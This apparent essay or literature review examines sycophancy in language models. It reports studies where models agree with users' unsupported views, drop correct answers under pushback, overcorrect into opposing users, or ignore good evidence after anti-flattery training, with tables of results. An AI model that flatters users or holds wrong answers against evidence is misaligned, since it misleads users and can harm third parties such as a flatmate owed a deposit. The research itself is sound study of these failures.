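Bhalla and Gligorić changed the prompt but not the training, which makes cause and effect clearer. They gave six models ten worked examples, each with five steps: identify what the user is suggesting, consider the answer under the opposite suggestion, consult general knowledge, state the answer that would be given if the user's view were ignored, and give a final answer. This prompt brought most models' scores close to zero on debate questions. When users sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. A score of 1.40 means the model answered yes about 25 times as often to users who leaned toward yes as to those who leaned toward no, while 0.02 means there was almost no difference.

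The prompt lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's average score from −0.06 to −0.23, mainly by changing how it responded to users who sounded less certain. With certain users, it scored −0.35 without the prompt and −0.37 with it. If all three levels of certainty count equally, the other two must have averaged about +0.09 without the prompt, so the prompt turned a slight lean toward less certain users into a lean against them. The new average of −0.23 corresponds to saying yes about 59 percent as often to users who lean toward yes as to users who lean toward no.

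A plain instruction not to be sycophantic was less reliable. It made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and Claude Haiku more opposed to its users. Christian and Mazor's instruction to GPT-4.1 had also caused overcorrection, so the problem isn't unique to Claude.

Haiku's tilt may partly be an artefact of how the questions were worded. Its lowest score without the prompt, −0.97, came from confident leading questions. For users who lean the other way, Bhalla and Gligorić negate the question, as in "Isn't it certainly not so?" A "yes" to that can mean "yes, you're right, it isn't", which agrees with the user but counts as opposing her. But Haiku 4.5 also resisted leading questions in Parikh's test, which didn't negate them.

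An overcorrected model might still respond sensibly to evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.6 by adding evidence for or against a claim to the prompts, and found that the model still took the evidence into account. But Sonnet's scores had ended up only slightly below zero, and they didn't run the test on Haiku.

### Ignoring a user and opposing her

A model can resist flattery without judging any better in two ways. It can oppose the user, treating her belief as a reason to say something else, which gives it a negative signed score. It can also ignore her and give the same answer whatever she believes, which gives it a score of zero. Ignoring who said what is right in the bet with the friend, because neither bettor offers any evidence. It becomes a fault when the user does have evidence, such as a copy of the lease in a dispute over a deposit. Training should teach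 selectivity, which means resisting unsupported pressure from a user while still accepting good evidence from her.

Yao and colleagues explain how a model can look selective when it has only become harder to sway. A claim in the prompt changes a model's answer only if its push is larger than the lead the model's preferred answer already has. In their open models, training after the base stage made that lead about 2 to 20 times as large, while the push generally didn't shrink, so claims changed the trained models' answers less often. The larger lead protects the preferred answer equally whether it is right or wrong, so it also makes the model's mistakes harder to correct.

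In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked four open models factual questions. If a model answered correctly, the user pushed for a wrong answer without giving a reason. If it answered incorrectly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer. The researchers then trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies to hold correct answers under pressure, to accept good evidence, or to do both. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. Negative numbers are good under "gives in", and positive numbers are good under "accepts evidence".

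| Type of question | Trained to hold firm: gives in | Trained to hold firm: accepts evidence | Trained on both: gives in | Trained on both: accepts evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −27 | 0 | −21 | +12 |
| Little-known facts | −42 | +10 | −47 | +14 |
| Fact-checking | −33 | −54 | −26 | +1 |
| Word problems in mathematics | −26 | −18 | +11 | +7 |

Training the model to hold firm removed more than half of its ability to accept corrections when checking facts, but on little-known facts it improved both firmness and acceptance of corrections. Across the four models and four kinds of question, this training reduced giving in to pressure in 12 of 16 cases. In nine of those 12, the model also became worse at accepting evidence on at least one measure, though sometimes only by a point or two. Training for both abilities did better, but in seven of the 16 cases it still didn't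 improve both. A developer who wants a model to resist pressure and still accept evidence therefore has to train and test for both, though the training may not succeed.

Ma and colleagues also found that users were at a disadvantage before any of this training. The share of wrong answers that models corrected was 7 to 15 points lower when a user introduced a note with "I think" than when the prompt called the same note a reference note. The notes contained the same evidence and supported the right answer, so models were more likely to disregard good evidence when it came from a user than when it came from a document. Some discount is still sensible, since anyone can be mistaken.

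Larger models show a similar link between resisting users and resisting other sources. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports how often models adopted an answer suggested by a user or by a source described as reliable, such as a textbook.

| | Follows the user | Follows a reliable source | User as a share of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% | 80% |

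Opus looks far less sycophantic than Sonnet, but it gave the user almost the same weight relative to a reliable source. It was less likely to change its answer, whoever made the suggestion. That isn't bad in itself, because in half of the questions the model had been right and the suggestion was wrong. However, Opus was also less likely to change its answer when the source would have corrected a mistake.

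Opus may just have been surer of its answers, as in Yao and colleagues' account. To allow for that, the study also compared each model with and without a prompt against sycophancy. The prompts mentioned only users, but they made models less willing to follow both users and reliable sources, and the two declines had a correlation of 0.87. In two small open models, setting 1,000 of the several billion weights to zero also made the models less responsive to corrections from experts and textbooks, although those weights were chosen only for their part in sycophantic answers. Performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

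Another experiment in the study casts doubt on the idea that models agree with users to win approval. Models followed a user's mistake about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer as when told that the user would. If models flatter on factual questions mainly because they give the user's claim too much weight, training them to seek approval less may not address the cause.

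Correcting for flattery can also make a model agree less often with users who are plainly right. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, used activation steering on an older model, Llama 3 8B. This method takes the difference between a model's internal activity when it agrees and when it disagrees, then adds that difference while the model is writing. Buchan tested both sides of each topic. The unsteered model agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, which is clearer evidence of flattery than agreement with either statement alone.

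Steering cut agreement on such topics by 89 percent. It also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by about 20 percent. The second figure directly measures errors against the user, which most tests of steering would miss because they include only the false statement. Steering still reduced flattery much more than it reduced agreement with true statements, so it wasn't a uniform push toward "no". The model's internal activity also differed between the two kinds of agreement, so it seems to have contained the information needed for a more precise correction, but this kind of steering couldn't use it.

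### When models have room to reason

The link between flattery and accepting correction may be weaker when models can think before they answer. *Room to Reconsider* gave four open models multiple-choice questions and then challenged their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could write up to a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) before giving a final answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B on one set of questions.

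| Length of reply allowed | Abandons a right answer | Corrects a wrong answer | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

With more room, the model corrected far more of its mistakes, and being questioned made it more accurate overall. But it also abandoned a larger share of its right answers. In the other models and question sets, that share rose slightly or stayed about the same.

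Whether challenging a model's answers improves its accuracy depends on how often it was right at first. If *a* is its initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*. Accuracy therefore rises when *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*). For Qwen3 4B with long replies, that threshold is 76 percent, and its initial accuracy was 66 percent, so it gained. A model with the same two rates but 90 percent initial accuracy would lose accuracy. The right amount of firmness therefore depends on the model's initial accuracy, and no fixed push in either direction can suit every question.

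The study also looked for a shared cause inside the models. With short replies, the internal signals that distinguished corrected mistakes from uncorrected ones also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon. With long replies, those signals no longer improved on predictions made from the model's own confidence. This suggests that a model that can't finish its reasoning has one general tendency to change its answer, while a model that can finish has separate tendencies to correct mistakes and to abandon right answers.

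That is encouraging for selectivity, but it doesn't overturn the results of Ma and colleagues. *Room to Reconsider* shows that the two behaviours can separate, not that training against flattery leaves correction unaffected. Its steering experiments either reduced both behaviours or had no effect, and none allowed full-length replies. The models had at most eight billion parameters, so large reasoning models may behave differently. The obvious next experiment is to repeat Ma and colleagues' training and let the models reason at length before they answer.

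### From wording to a friend's loss

None of these studies includes someone who loses out if the user gets her way, so they bear on the bet only indirectly. They do make one part of the compensation explanation more believable. Ben Natan and Tsur's guess about raters and fairness requires a model's push against the user to depend on a cue, and Parikh's results suggest that this can happen in current models. But a model that reacts to the phrasing of a request, such as an added "right?", won't necessarily react to a fact about the situation, such as a friend who stands to lose money.

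Other details suggest that the two effects are separate. The bet prompts don't include "right?". They state the user's view plainly ("I said that A while my friend said B"), which is closer to "I've settled on Luna", a wording that made models more agreeable. Mistral Large leaned toward the friend in the bet, but none of the four Mistral models that Parikh tested clearly resisted "right?", with scores between −2 and +14. This comparison is weak because Mistral Large wasn't among the four.

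Claude Sonnet 3.7 came out in February 2025, and the version of Mistral Large in the bet dates from November 2024, so training that began in response to OpenAI's later rollback can't have caused either model's lean toward the friend. Earlier training against flattery could have, since Anthropic's researchers were already studying the problem in 2023, but neither company has published enough about these models to check.

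A model that leans against the user in one setting may also not do so in disputes between people. Bhalla and Gligorić tested their six models on Reddit conflicts as well as debate questions, with the user saying how sure they were that the writer of the post was or wasn't to blame. Claude Haiku 4.5 opposed its users on the debate questions, but on the conflicts it moved toward their view at every level of certainty, as the other five models did. These users were judging other people's conflicts, so the study didn't test whether a model sides with a user who is involved in one. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found no consistent sign that factual and social flattery share a mechanism. Training that overcorrects on factual questions could therefore leave a model as ready as before to take the user's side against her sister.

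Stubbornness is the more predictable risk for third parties. Suppose a user asks whether he may keep a flatmate's deposit, then adds that the lease says he must return it. A model that has learned to hold its first answer may go on telling him to keep the money, and the flatmate would lose the deposit. If the model had first told him to return it and the lease let him keep it, the same stubbornness would cost him the deposit. This failure favours neither side in general, so a signed score alone wouldn't reveal it.

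A researcher could test the link to the bet directly with an open model. The model would judge the same disputes with and without a bet, before and after the kind of training that Ma and colleagues used. If the training teaches judgment, errors in the user's favor should fall without a rise in errors against her. If it teaches a blanket push the other way, errors against her would rise whether or not anyone had bet. Only a rise confined to disputes in which the friend stands to lose would link training against flattery to what Ben Natan and Tsur call moral remorse.
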